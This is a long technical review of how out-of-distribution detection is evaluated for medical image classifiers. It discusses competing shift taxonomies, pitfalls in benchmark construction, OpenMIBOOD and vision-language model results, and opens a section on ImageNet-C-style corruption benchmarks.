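Cao and colleagues used non-medical photographs, handwritten digits and random noise as unfamiliar images. Gutbrod and colleagues object that non-medical photographs have little relevance in medicine. This objection is fair for a classifier that receives its images straight from the scanner, but less fair for the brain tumour classifier in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Gupta and Monga, 2026), which is on a web page where users upload their own files.

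### Three classifications, and a CT scan that fits none of them easily

Cao and colleagues sort OOD images into three use cases, according to why the images are OOD. Use case 1 covers images unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray given to a chest classifier or an MRI given to an X-ray classifier. Use case 2 covers incorrectly prepared images, including those that are blurred, show the wrong view or have the wrong file format. Less obviously, it also covers images taken with a different acquisition protocol. Use case 3 covers properly made images of a kind missing from the training data, such as images of an unseen disease. The boundaries are rough. For example, Cao and colleagues put children's chest X-rays in use case 2, although these images are correctly prepared and fit use case 3 at least as well.

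Gutbrod and colleagues sort images mainly by how closely they resemble the training images, adapting a scheme from OpenOOD, a benchmark of everyday photographs. Covariate-shifted in-distribution (cs-ID) images keep the training labels but look different. Near-OOD images resemble the training images in content or style, and far-OOD images differ in both.

The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, by Hong and colleagues, starts with seven things that can change: the type of scan, the body region, the view, the image quality, the acquisition protocol, the class of the target and the patient group. Whether a change matters depends on the task. For example, a new background behind a familiar object is a problem for a program that classifies scenes, but not for one that classifies objects. The survey then distinguishes covariate, semantic and contextual shift. It adds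 the last category for changes such as the one from X-ray to CT, where the labels may still apply but the image is so different that the classifier is likely to fail.

The schemes differ most on a change from MRI to CT. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on T1-weighted MRI, and also had CT scans of people from the same study. The type of scan doesn't change whether someone has Alzheimer's, so by the strict definition the CT scans are cs-ID. Gutbrod and colleagues count them as near-OOD because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT and the classifier will probably be unreliable, but they keep T2-weighted MRI in cs-ID. Cao and colleagues' scheme classifies the CT scans as unrelated inputs, the same category as a photograph of a cat.

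| Image | By what went wrong | By resemblance | By type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT instead of MRI | Unrelated input | Near-OOD (strictly, cs-ID) | Contextual |
| Same type of scan, new scanner | Incorrectly prepared | cs-ID | Covariate |
| Unseen disease | Missing from training data | Near-OOD | Semantic |

Changing which images count as OOD can change the AUROC even when the detector's scores stay the same. Suppose an evaluator has 100 ordinary T1 scans, 100 T1 scans showing a stroke and 100 CT scans. A detector gives all the ordinary scans low scores, the stroke scans intermediate scores and the CT scans high scores. If both the stroke scans and the CT scans count as OOD, the AUROC is 1.00. If the CT scans count as ID because their labels still apply, the AUROC is 0.50, since the stroke scans score higher than the ordinary scans but lower than the CT scans.

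### Should the detector flag covariate shift?

OpenOOD includes a test that groups cs-ID images with ordinary ID images, so a detector scores worse if it flags images whose labels still apply. OpenOOD presents this as a test of how well the whole system copes with new conditions, as well as how well it detects OOD images. The test penalises a detector that would in effect switch off the classifier whenever a hospital changes its scanner.

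Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to measure the two abilities separately, because a combined score can hide which one failed. They also argue that medical training data are often scarce or restricted for privacy reasons, so making the classifier work on every scanner may be unrealistic, and detecting a change of scanner may be a more useful goal. Their benchmark tests whether detectors can tell cs-ID images from ID images.

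Golhar, Bobrow and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Colonoscopy Lesion Classification Using Semi-Supervised Deep Learning*, trained networks to recognise precancerous growths in ordinary white-light colonoscopy images. They then used narrow-band images, which doctors take under filtered light, in two experiments. When the networks had to classify these images, they got 78–80% right. When they had to flag the same images as OOD, the AUROC was 0.53 for a standard network and 0.71 for one that had also learned to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images. They say that telling the two kinds of light apart is not a clinical need in itself, and that they used it as a stand-in for other shifts.

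The accuracy isn't strong evidence for classifying narrow-band images. About 82% of the labelled images in the study show precancerous growths, so a program that labelled every image "precancerous" would be about as accurate. The networks correctly recognised only 35% and 14% of the other growths.

Whether to flag shifted images should depend on the classifier's measured performance on them, for each finding and at the cut-off in actual use. Measuring this requires labelled images from the new scanner, which a hospital usually lacks at first, so flagging is the cautious choice until it has them. If the classifier performs well on them, every further flag for that scanner is a false alarm. An evaluator can cover both situations by separately reporting the share of cs-ID images that are flagged, alongside the classifier's accuracy on them.

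### Faults in the choice of images

#### Simple cues

If a brightness histogram can separate the ID and OOD sets, a high AUROC says little about whether a detector can recognise anything more subtle. Suppose the average brightness of ID images follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while that of OOD images has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Using brightness alone as the OOD score gives

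AUROC = Φ[(0.60 − 0.30) / √(0.05² + 0.10²)] = Φ(2.68) = 0.996

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

Which set of unfamiliar images is harder to detect can depend on the OOD score used. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models*, Güneş (2026) trained a network to recognise organs on small abdominal CT images and tested it with two OOD sets, close-up images of skin and stained tissue slides. One score was the network's estimate of its own "epistemic" uncertainty, the part that comes from too little relevant training. It reached an AUROC of 0.978 on skin and 0.733 on tissue. The softmax score from the same network had the opposite order, with 0.776 on skin and 0.881 on tissue. Güneş suggests that tissue slides look more like CT scans, which could explain the first result but not the second.

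Another possible explanation for much of the 0.978 is brightness or contrast, because the uncertainty depends on signal strength. In simplified form, each block of the network contributes v × m², where v is fixed after training and m is the average strength of the signal entering the block. Doubling that average quadruples the block's contribution, whatever the image shows. Güneş acknowledges that the estimate is in effect a measure of input magnitude, but the study does not compare it with brightness alone. On the CT images themselves, the uncertainty had almost no correlation with the classifier's errors (0.010).

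Lotfi and colleagues got an AUROC of 1.000 on the same public collections of CT and tissue images, using a different classifier and their flow-based detector. The three results for nominally the same pair of datasets are therefore 0.733, 0.881 and 1.000. They have little bearing on hospital practice, since a CT classifier is unlikely to receive a tissue slide and a file-type check would catch one.

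Simple cues are less of a problem when the task is to catch wrong files. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the perfect AUROC on photographs of the retina came mostly from roundness, dark corners and smooth texture. The classifier built on hand-made measurements didn't need fine detail, and still got 99.9% of the external test images right when they were shrunk to an eighth of their original size. It took 31 milliseconds per image, compared with 183 for the deep network on the same kind of processor. This is good evidence that a simple, fast check is enough for a developer who wants to keep chest X-rays out of an eye clinic's software. It doesn't show which method would be better at catching a blurred retina or an unfamiliar eye disease, because those photographs are also round with dark corners and both methods already had the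 maximum score.

#### Traces of the source

Images from different collections can differ in borders, compression, sharpness and cropping. When images of the OOD disease come from one collection and the ID images from another, a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising the collection rather than the disease.

Gutbrod and colleagues tried to remove such traces. They cropped the black surround from one set of surgical videos, kept the proportions of the ID images, and removed the skull from brain scans. They left out poor-quality scans of stroke patients so that the detector could not use image quality to identify the strokes. They also dropped scans in which the stroke or tumour lay outside the central part of the brain that the classifier examines, because the detector would have had nothing to find in them.

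Preparing the images can also create differences between the familiar and unfamiliar sets. Lotfi and colleagues removed the skull from their brain scans and aligned them to a standard template, but only resized, normalised and cropped the scans of the abdomen and spine. This may have contributed to the perfect AUROC on other organs, although a detector could probably distinguish an abdomen from a brain without it. Resizing can also remove real differences. Güneş reduced every OOD image to 28 by 28 pixels and removed the colour, which is the most obvious difference between a skin image and a CT scan.

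A detector that flags films because they come from an unfamiliar hospital would miss a rare disease in a local patient, and would flag the other hospital's healthy patients as often as those with the disease. There is still a reasonable objection to this matching, because in practice a patient with a rare disease may well arrive with films from another hospital, and such a detector would get those films to a radiologist.

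#### Overlapping classes

Some OOD sets contain the same classes that the classifier was trained to recognise. In Gutbrod and colleagues' microscopy test, the classifier separates dividing cells, cells that look as if they are dividing but are not, and everything else. The near-OOD images come from other tumour types, some of them in dogs, but contain the same three classes. If the classifier correctly labels a dividing cell from a dog and the detector does not flag it as OOD, the benchmark still counts it as a miss.

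Overlap also lowers the best possible AUROC. If 30% of the OOD images are indistinguishable from ID images, a detector that ranks all the others perfectly scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. An evaluator who doesn't know about the overlap would blame the detector for the missing 0.15.

#### Tuning on the OOD data used for testing

Cao and colleagues call it overly optimistic to tune a detector on one part of an OOD dataset and test it on another part, for example by choosing the threshold that best separates chest films from handwritten digits and then testing on more digits. They instead divided the unrelated images for their chest classifier into 14 groups (nine datasets and five body parts), picked three at random for tuning, and tested on the rest. For unseen diseases, they tuned on one and tested on the other three, so a detector tuned on enlarged hearts might be tested on pneumothorax.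 The gaps between the best four methods closed as the researchers added tuning datasets, so a ranking of detectors also depends on how much OOD data the developer had.

Gutbrod and colleagues used separate images for tuning and testing, but took both from the same OOD collections. This is less of a problem for the post-hoc detectors they tested, most of which have few settings, than for a detector trained on OOD examples. Still, a hospital can't tune a detector on unfamiliar images it hasn't received yet. Lotfi and colleagues chose the final version of their flow model for CT images using breast ultrasound as the OOD set, and did not use ultrasound in the test.

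#### Very small test sets

Gupta and Monga tested their brain tumour system on 50 MRI images and 50 OOD images, a mix of photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. It classified 99% of them correctly. The system first rejects any image whose red, green and blue values differ by 20 or more on average. This check uses no neural network, and on its own it classified 97% of the images correctly.

With only 50 MRI images and 50 OOD images, the figures are very uncertain. The system caught all 50 OOD images, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. It flagged one MRI image, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11%. The count of one is also odd, because the colour check alone flagged three MRI images, and the system is supposed to reject everything the colour check rejects. Gupta and Monga call the benchmark preliminary and note that it lacks ultrasound,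 brain CT and damaged MRI images.

A large benchmark can include groups too small to give a precise AUROC. Lotfi and colleagues' AUROC of 0.601 for African patients comes from 60 OOD scans and 155 ID scans, and a standard approximation puts the true value between about 0.51 and 0.69. A large set of images can also come from few patients. Golhar and colleagues tested on 1,685 narrow-band images, but all their labelled images came from 132 videos, each of a single growth. Many frames of one growth provide much less evidence about detection than the same number of frames from different patients.

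#### Pretrained models that have seen the OOD images

A detector's pretrained network may have been trained on images that the evaluator calls unfamiliar. One version of Abdi and colleagues' detector uses a diffusion model trained on tissue slides to score all their colour datasets. When blood cells are the ID images, every other dataset counts as far-OOD, apparently including the collection of tissue slides used to train the model. Compared with retraining a model for each ID dataset, using pretrained models raised the average near-OOD AUROC from 0.778 to 0.833 but lowered the far-OOD average from 0.983 to 0.937. This drop would be expected if some of the OOD images resembled the pretrained model's training images, though it could have other causes.

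It is harder to check whether a foundation model has already seen the "unfamiliar" images, because its training collection is so large. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) searched for benchmark images in a collection of 1.85 million figures from medical papers, which many foundation models train on. They studied benchmarks for answering questions about medical images, but the same method can be applied to OOD detection. In one benchmark, 19.8% of images had an extremely close match according to one image-comparison network, and 4.2% according to a stricter one. They looked at all 20 of the stricter network's matches and found that nearly all showed the same type of image and the same view of a different patient. At most one was a possible copy.

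Evidence that a model probably hasn't memorised the test images is reassuring for most benchmarks, but an OOD detection test can also be compromised by similar images in the training data. If a foundation model has learned from thousands of pneumothorax films, pneumothorax can't represent a disease that is new to the model, even if the classifier built on top of it has no such label. It can still represent a disease missing from that classifier's labels, so evaluators should say which of the two they are testing.

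### Starting from the clinical hazards

An evaluator can avoid most of these faults by listing what could go wrong in a particular hospital before looking for datasets. Each hazard then gets its own OOD set, a decision about what the system should do, and a list of everything else that should stay the same. For the hospital with the adult chest X-ray classifier, the list might begin like this:

| Hazard | Wanted response | OOD images | Keep the same |
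|---|---|---|---|
| Knee film in the chest queue | Reject | Knee films from the same hospital | Scanner, file format, image size |
| Lateral view | Reject, unless tests show the classifier can read it | Lateral films of the ID patients | Patients, scanner, date |
| New scanner | Recheck the classifier, then read the films if it is accurate | Frontal films from the new scanner | Age, sex, mix of diseases |
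| Pneumothorax, with no such label | Send to a radiologist | Local pneumothorax films, none of them in training | Scanner, view, age, medical devices |

Medical devices are on the list because many patients with a treated pneumothorax have a chest drain. A detector might flag the drain rather than the pneumothorax, and so miss untreated patients, who are in more danger. The evaluator should include X-rays of pneumothorax without drains, and in-distribution X-rays with drains fitted for other reasons.

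When the only available films of a disease come from another hospital, the evaluator can add a control group of ordinary films from that hospital. If the detector separates the disease films from the local ID films with an AUROC of 0.90, and the control films from the local ID films with an AUROC of 0.88, it is mostly detecting the change of hospital, not the disease. Comparing the disease films with the control films is more informative because both come from the same hospital.

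Before testing the detector, it is worth checking whether average brightness, image size and colour alone can separate the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones in each pair of sets. If they can, the pair is suitable for testing whether the detector rejects wrong files, but not whether it recognises disease. The evaluator should also reserve some hazards entirely for tuning and report results separately for each of the others.

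An evaluator needs around 140 independent patients for each hazard to estimate a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, and more for a narrower margin. Finding that many patients with a rare disease may take several hospitals, each with its own control group.

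## What the medical benchmarks have found

When each research team chooses its own familiar and unfamiliar images, a new detector can look better because its test was easier. OpenOOD, a benchmark of everyday photographs, addresses this with shared image sets and open-source code, and its second version covers more than 50 methods. Gutbrod and colleagues extended that code to medical images as OpenMIBOOD. In their tests, softmax confidence did little better than guessing on near-OOD images, and much of the best detector's lead seems to come from detecting changes of scanner and stain.

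The main medical benchmark before OpenMIBOOD was the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge. Its ID images were brain MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of patients over 50 referred for colonoscopy. The OOD images had artificial damage or alterations, or showed medical conditions absent from the ID scans. Performance varied so much between kinds of anomaly that no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use. Gutbrod and colleagues object that the challenge covered too few medical fields and gave researchers no common framework for comparing detectors.

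### How OpenMIBOOD works

OpenMIBOOD consists of three separate benchmarks, with 14 datasets between them. Each has its own classifier.

| | Cells | Surgery | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Tell dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue | Name the instrument in view (six types, or none) | Tell Alzheimer's disease from a healthy brain |
| ID images | Crops from microscope slides, one tumour type and scanner | Smoke-free video frames of gallbladder removals | T1-weighted MRI |
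| cs-ID images | Same tumour type, other scanners | Frames with medium or heavy smoke | T2-weighted MRI; T1 scans from a withheld scanner |
| Near-OOD images | Other tumour types, some in dogs | Other instruments, in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney operations | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD images | Cervical cells and breast needle samples, other stains | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |
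| Classifier's F1 score | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.737 |
| ID test images | 251 crops from 5 slides | 427 frames from 1 operation | 181 scans |

The F1 score combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class. A perfect classifier scores 1, so all three make a fair number of mistakes on familiar images.

Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 post-hoc detectors on each classifier, after tuning their settings on other images from the same near-OOD collections.

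### Results on each benchmark

The table gives the AUROC of seven of the 24 detectors. "Mean" is the average of the three near-OOD figures, which Gutbrod and colleagues used for their ranking.

| Detector | Cells, near | Cells, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain, near | Brain, far | Mean, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.918 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
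| ViM | 0.627 | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.553 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.807 |
| Residual | 0.658 | 0.924 | 0.770 | 0.573 | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.632 | 0.909 | 0.765 | 0.515 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.616 | 0.902 | 0.554 | 0.378 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.716 |
| Softmax | 0.559 | 0.809 | 0.502 | 0.325 | 0.535 | 0.785 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.845 | 0.402 | 0.343 | 0.494 | 0.697 | 0.488 |

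ViM comes second with a mean of 0.807, but that figure averages a near-perfect result on brain scans with a poor one on cells. To catch 95% of the near-OOD cells, ViM would have to flag 84% of the ID cells, on average over the seven near-OOD groups. (The paper defines this figure, FPR@95, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. But the value for each dataset is a multiple of 1/251, 1/427 or 1/181, so it must be a share of the ID test images.)

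#### Brain scans

The brain results are weaker evidence than they look. Gutbrod and colleagues report that ViM separated stroke scans from ID scans with an AUROC of 0.982. It also reached 0.976 on scans from the withheld scanner, which show the same two conditions as the ID scans. The stroke scans come from a different collection, with patients from many research groups, so ViM may have detected the change of source rather than the strokes. The withheld scanner was unusual, though, and scans from a more typical one might have been harder to detect. The perfect far-OOD scores come from fewer than 50 scans of hearts and abdomens.

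#### Surgery video

On surgery video, ViM had a much lower AUROC on far-OOD images (0.553) than on near-OOD images (0.811). Its AUROC was 0.917 for robotic instruments in pig operations, but only 0.606 for eye surgery and 0.500 for bowel polyps. Gutbrod and colleagues chose the settings to suit near-OOD images, which may have contributed to the gap.

The polyp images also show that a missed OOD image can be harmless. Only ten of the 1,000 images contain a surgical instrument, so "no instrument" is the correct label for nearly all of them. The classifier gave that label to polyp images with more confidence than to ID frames. The benchmark still counts a miss for every polyp image the detector fails to flag.

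Several detectors did worse than guessing on frames with medium smoke. Softmax had an AUROC of 0.238 and k-nearest neighbours 0.240, which means that both usually rated smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier focuses mostly on the instruments, while the smoke is often elsewhere in the picture. That could explain why a detector would fail to separate smoky frames from clear ones, which would give an AUROC near 0.5, but not why it would usually rank them in the wrong order.

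The video split may explain the rest. All the clear test frames come from one operation that was not in the training data. The smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied clear frames for training. A detector could therefore score smoky frames from those four as familiar, because the training data showed the same patients' organs under the same lighting. If the one unseen operation also looks unusual in other ways, that would lower the AUROC on every surgical OOD set. Testing on clear frames from a second unseen operation would help to settle this.

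### Why the top result may be misleading

The detector with the highest mean, 0.961, is a multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis distance. It measures the distance at each layer of the network and takes a weighted sum. The single-layer version, which uses only the features just before the final layer, reached 0.786.

The extra layers help because a new scanner or stain changes edges, colours and simple shapes across the whole image. Early layers respond to these features, but later layers discard much of this detail.

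The cell benchmark allows a fairly clean test of what the multi-layer detector responds to, because two of the seven near-OOD groups, domains 5 and 7, differ from the ID slides only in tumour type. The institute, scanner and staining protocol are the same.

| Change from the ID images | AUROC of the multi-layer detector |
|---|---|
| New scanner, same tumour type (two groups) | 0.986 and 0.998 |
| New tumour type, with a new scanner or stain as well (five groups) | 0.990 to 0.997 |
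| New tumour type, same scanner and stain (two groups) | 0.715 and 0.738 |

The detector almost always detects a new scanner, whether or not the tumour type has also changed, but is much worse at detecting a new tumour type alone. To catch 95% of the images in domains 5 and 7, it would have to flag 84% and 87% of the ID images. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore mark its results as potentially misleading. In most of their near-OOD sets, the scanner, hospital or stain changes along with the content, so the average mainly measures how well a detector picks up those non-content changes.

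The multi-layer detector was still the best of the 24 on both same-scanner groups, where the second-best detectors reached AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.599. It would also suit a hospital that wants to be alerted when its scanner changes. But a hospital that wants to find unfamiliar disease in scans from its own machines should expect an AUROC closer to 0.72 than 0.96.

#### Choosing the layer weights

Another problem is that the multi-layer detector needs OOD examples to set its weights. It uses logistic regression to find the weights that best separate ID validation images from OOD ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) repeated this step with different OOD sets in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*. The weights favoured early layers for some of the cell sets, intermediate layers for some surgery sets and later layers for everyday photographs. Two near-OOD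 sets of photographs also led to different weights, even with the same classifier. A hospital that tunes the detector on one kind of unfamiliar image may therefore make it worse at detecting another.

Krumpl and colleagues propose PRISM, a detector that uses several layers and needs no OOD examples. It joins the features from these layers into one long list and finds the 512 main directions in which ID images vary. The score multiplies the Mahalanobis distance along those directions by the squared length of the part of the features that lies outside them. PRISM averaged 0.949 over all the OpenMIBOOD tasks, near-OOD and far-OOD together. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.984, and the best other method in the same table that scores by Mahalanobis distance alone averaged 0.841. On ImageNet photographs, PRISM reached 0.900 and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector 0.544.

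PRISM's result makes it less likely that the multi-layer approach works only when the developer has OOD examples. It doesn't remove the doubt about scanners, because PRISM also uses early layers. Its average of 0.920 on the cell benchmark covers both images from the same scanner as the ID slides and images from other scanners and stains.

### More confident on unfamiliar instruments

Softmax confidence can work as an OOD score only if the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar images. Gutbrod and colleagues found a case of the opposite in the surgery benchmark. One of the six instruments is a grasper, a tool for holding tissue. The classifier's average confidence was 79.07% when it labelled something in an ID frame as a grasper, and 94.04% when it gave that label to a robotic instrument in a pig operation.

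When the OOD score is one minus the confidence, it averages 0.21 for the familiar graspers and 0.06 for the unfamiliar instruments in the pig frames. Any threshold that flags most of the pig frames would flag even more of the familiar graspers. Detectors that use only the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 0.337 on the pig operations.

A two-dimensional plot of the network's features shows the pig frames clustered near the grasper class. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to label any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class as "grasper". Its training neither taught nor discouraged this.

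Scores based on features rather than outputs don't always solve the problem. On the same pig frames, the k-nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.409, as expected if the frames lie close to the graspers. The single-layer Mahalanobis distance reached 0.948 and the residual score 0.955. Both give extra weight to directions in which ID images hardly vary, so the robotic instruments probably differ from graspers mainly in those directions.

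A developer also cannot fix the softmax or energy score simply by reversing it. Reversing the energy score would raise its AUROC on the pig operations from 0.144 to 0.856, but lower its AUROC on unfamiliar instruments in ordinary gallbladder operations from 0.608 to 0.392.

Similar failures occurred on brain scans. Softmax had an AUROC of 0.194 on T2-weighted MRI, so the Alzheimer's classifier was usually more confident on a type of scan that was not in its training data than on the type it was trained on.

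### Do the rankings reverse on everyday photographs?

Gutbrod and colleagues also ran the 24 detectors on OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. The detectors that did best on photographs tended to do badly on medical images, and vice versa. The table gives near-OOD results for both. SCALE and ASH, the top two on photographs, modify the features just before the final layer and then compute the energy score.

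| Detector | ImageNet photographs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.597 |
| ASH | 0.796 | 0.576 |
| Energy | 0.764 | 0.488 |
| Softmax | 0.760 | 0.532 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.545 | 0.961 |
| Residual | 0.484 | 0.798 |

SCALE ranked first on photographs but only tenth of the 24 detectors on medical images, far behind the leaders. ViM came closest to doing well on both.

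#### Possible explanations

Gutbrod and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. The first is that medical images vary less than ImageNet images. The average standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in the cell and surgery images and 0.23 in ImageNet. The second is that medical classifiers have few classes compared with ImageNet's 1,000. Both could make the features of each class cluster more tightly, which would make it easier to measure how far a new image lies from them.

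Krumpl and colleagues' results give some indirect support to the second idea. They tested detectors on two collections of small photographs, one with 100 categories and one with ten. With 100 categories, softmax scored 0.786 and the single-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 0.638, but with ten the two were about equal (0.880 and 0.887). Having fewer categories seems to improve the Mahalanobis distance relative to softmax, although it didn't produce nearly as large a lead as the one on medical images.

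The choice of OOD images is another likely cause. Features retain traces of the scanner that the classifier's output may lose, so a benchmark with many scanner changes favours feature scores. On the five groups of near-OOD cells with a new scanner or stain, the single-layer Mahalanobis distance, a feature score, averaged 0.653 and softmax averaged 0.555. On the two groups where only the tumour type changed, the gap narrowed, with averages of 0.581 and 0.569.

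#### A conflicting result on ImageNet

Krumpl and colleagues reran OpenMIBOOD and confirmed that Mahalanobis distance outperforms softmax and energy on medical images. Averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images, the single-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 0.835, compared with 0.578 for softmax and 0.551 for energy.

Their ImageNet results are the opposite of Gutbrod and colleagues'. The single-layer Mahalanobis distance reached 0.898 and energy reached 0.417, so by these figures the Mahalanobis distance is the better choice on photographs as well as on medical images.

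Krumpl and colleagues add a third category for extremely unfamiliar OOD images, but this can't explain the gap if the near and far groups are the same in both studies. Gutbrod and colleagues report 0.554 near and 0.743 far for the single-layer Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet, so even a perfect score on the third group would raise the average to only 0.766. One possible cause is a differently trained ImageNet network, since the ranking of detectors varies between networks. The poor performance of output scores on OpenMIBOOD is well supported, but the claim that they are the best choice for photographs is not well supported while this conflict is unresolved.

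### Tests on diseases from the same collection

Output scores do better in some other medical tests. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used four collections of skin and tissue images, treating some classes in each as ID and the rest as OOD. In one skin collection, 40 of the 198 classes were ID. The softmax score averaged 0.728, well above its near-OOD average of 0.532 in OpenMIBOOD. The energy score averaged 0.739.

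The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. Ye and colleagues' OOD images show classes the classifier wasn't trained on, so it is often unclear which known label fits best. OpenMIBOOD's near-OOD cells belong to the classifier's own three classes, so high confidence on them may be justified. Still, 0.728 is a weak result. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, softmax also accepted 82% of the OOD ones.

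Ye and colleagues also tested whether occasional help from a doctor could improve detection after deployment. Their system, CHILD, sends at most 5% of incoming images to a doctor, choosing those with scores near an estimated boundary between ID and OOD. It stores the features of the images the doctor has judged, and when a later image resembles one of them, it adjusts that image's OOD score to match the doctor's judgment. Adding CHILD to the best existing detector raised the average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.819 and cut the share of OOD images let through from 73% to 60%.

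Most of the gain came from having the doctor's answers rather than from how the system chose images. When it chose images at random but used the answers in the same way, the AUROC was 0.814. These tests used the benchmark's own labels as the doctor's answers, so the answers were never late or mistaken.

Researchers still test some recent methods only on OOD images that seem easy to detect. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on skin or tissue images and used chest X-rays, head CT scans and ordinary photographs as OOD. Their method reached an AUROC of at least 0.93 in every combination, but none of the tests involved a new skin disease or a new scanner.

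Other detectors gave unstable results even on tests of this kind. With the same chest X-rays as OOD images and the same type of network, softmax had an AUROC of 0.975 when the ID images were tissue and 0.547 when they were skin. FeatureNorm, which uses the size of the network's features, had an AUROC of 0.905 for separating skin images from those X-rays on one network and 0.231 on a larger network of the same family.

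In pathology, Kahya and colleagues tested their detector, ZIO, more broadly, on more than 14,700 whole slides from five large collections. They point out that most earlier pathology studies scored small patches of a slide, and that early ones often used very different tissue as OOD, such as healthy colon for a prostate cancer model. A whole slide is harder because it can contain both familiar and unfamiliar tissue.

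### Benchmarks for vision-language models

Vision-language models, which compare images with written descriptions, need their own tests because they can detect OOD images without a classifier trained for the task. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) report that even for everyday photographs, the older benchmarks have become too easy to show differences between the best methods. They built three harder benchmarks, and no method was consistently best on all three.

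#### A test of three kinds of shift

Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic medical comparison in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*. For each of several medical fields, they collected images of a new disease, images with the original labels but a different appearance or source, and everyday photographs. In the chest test, for example, the in-distribution images were X-rays of healthy people and pneumonia patients, the new disease was COVID-19 pneumonia, and the images with a different appearance were CT scans.

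The basic detector uses the highest softmax probability over the label descriptions. Ju and colleagues also tried more detailed descriptions, which mention features such as a lesion's shape and its place in the body. The table lists the AUROC with basic descriptions first, then with detailed ones.

| Model | New disease | Same labels, different images | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye (FLAIR) | 0.539, 0.667 | 0.424, 0.877 | 0.764, 0.824 |
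| Chest (UniMedCLIP) | 0.537, 0.711 | 0.759, 0.825 | 0.629, 0.351 |
| Tissue (QuiltNet) | 0.559, 0.630 | 0.398, 0.375 | 0.519, 0.593 |

Detailed descriptions improved detection of new diseases in all three fields, but made the chest model much worse at rejecting everyday photographs. The chest model's AUROC on photographs fell to about 0.13 with another version of the descriptions. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models confidently put nearly all everyday photographs into a single medical category. A general-purpose model with little medical training detected the photographs with an AUROC of 0.99, but couldn't classify the medical images.

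#### Vision-language models on OpenMIBOOD

Two later studies adapted OpenMIBOOD. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) tested two medical vision-language models on the cell and brain benchmarks. They left out the surgery benchmark because neither model had been trained on surgical images.

On near-OOD cells, the basic detector had AUROCs of 0.505 and 0.527 with the two models. Rai and colleagues' method, which averages the scores from a few selected layers, had an AUROC of 0.546 with one model and 0.364 with the other on the same cells. On near-OOD brain scans, their method reached 1.000 and 0.973, but that test was easier than the original because it kept the CT scans and dropped the strokes and tumours.

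*CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on the cells, an AUROC of 0.875 with one of the same models. The detector takes the similarity between the image and every description at several layers, adds a compressed version of the image features, and uses all of these values to compute a Mahalanobis distance. Islam and colleagues call the method zero-shot because they don't retrain the model, but it uses 1,815 unlabelled ID images to learn what is normal. With the other model, a Mahalanobis distance on the image features alone did better than the full method.

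The improvement from about 0.55 to 0.875 suggests that the vision-language model's features contain much more information about the shift than its highest text-matching probability does. The comparison with the earlier studies is inexact because Islam and colleagues used 513 ID test images instead of 251. Five of their seven near-OOD groups also involve a new scanner or stain, so the average doesn't show how well the detector would notice a new tumour type on slides from a familiar scanner. Islam and colleagues report that semantic shifts remain difficult.

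## Corruption benchmarks, from ImageNet-C to medical versions

Scans from another hospital can differ from the training images in several ways at once. Corruption benchmarks instead use software to damage ordinary test images, usually one fault at a time and in graded amounts. Researchers first built them to measure classifier accuracy on damaged images, and later reused them to test detectors. The same detector can pass or fail depending on which damaged images it is supposed to flag. Results on artificial damage are also only a rough guide to how a detector will perform on scans from another hospital.

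### How ImageNet-C works

Most of these benchmarks follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
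- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

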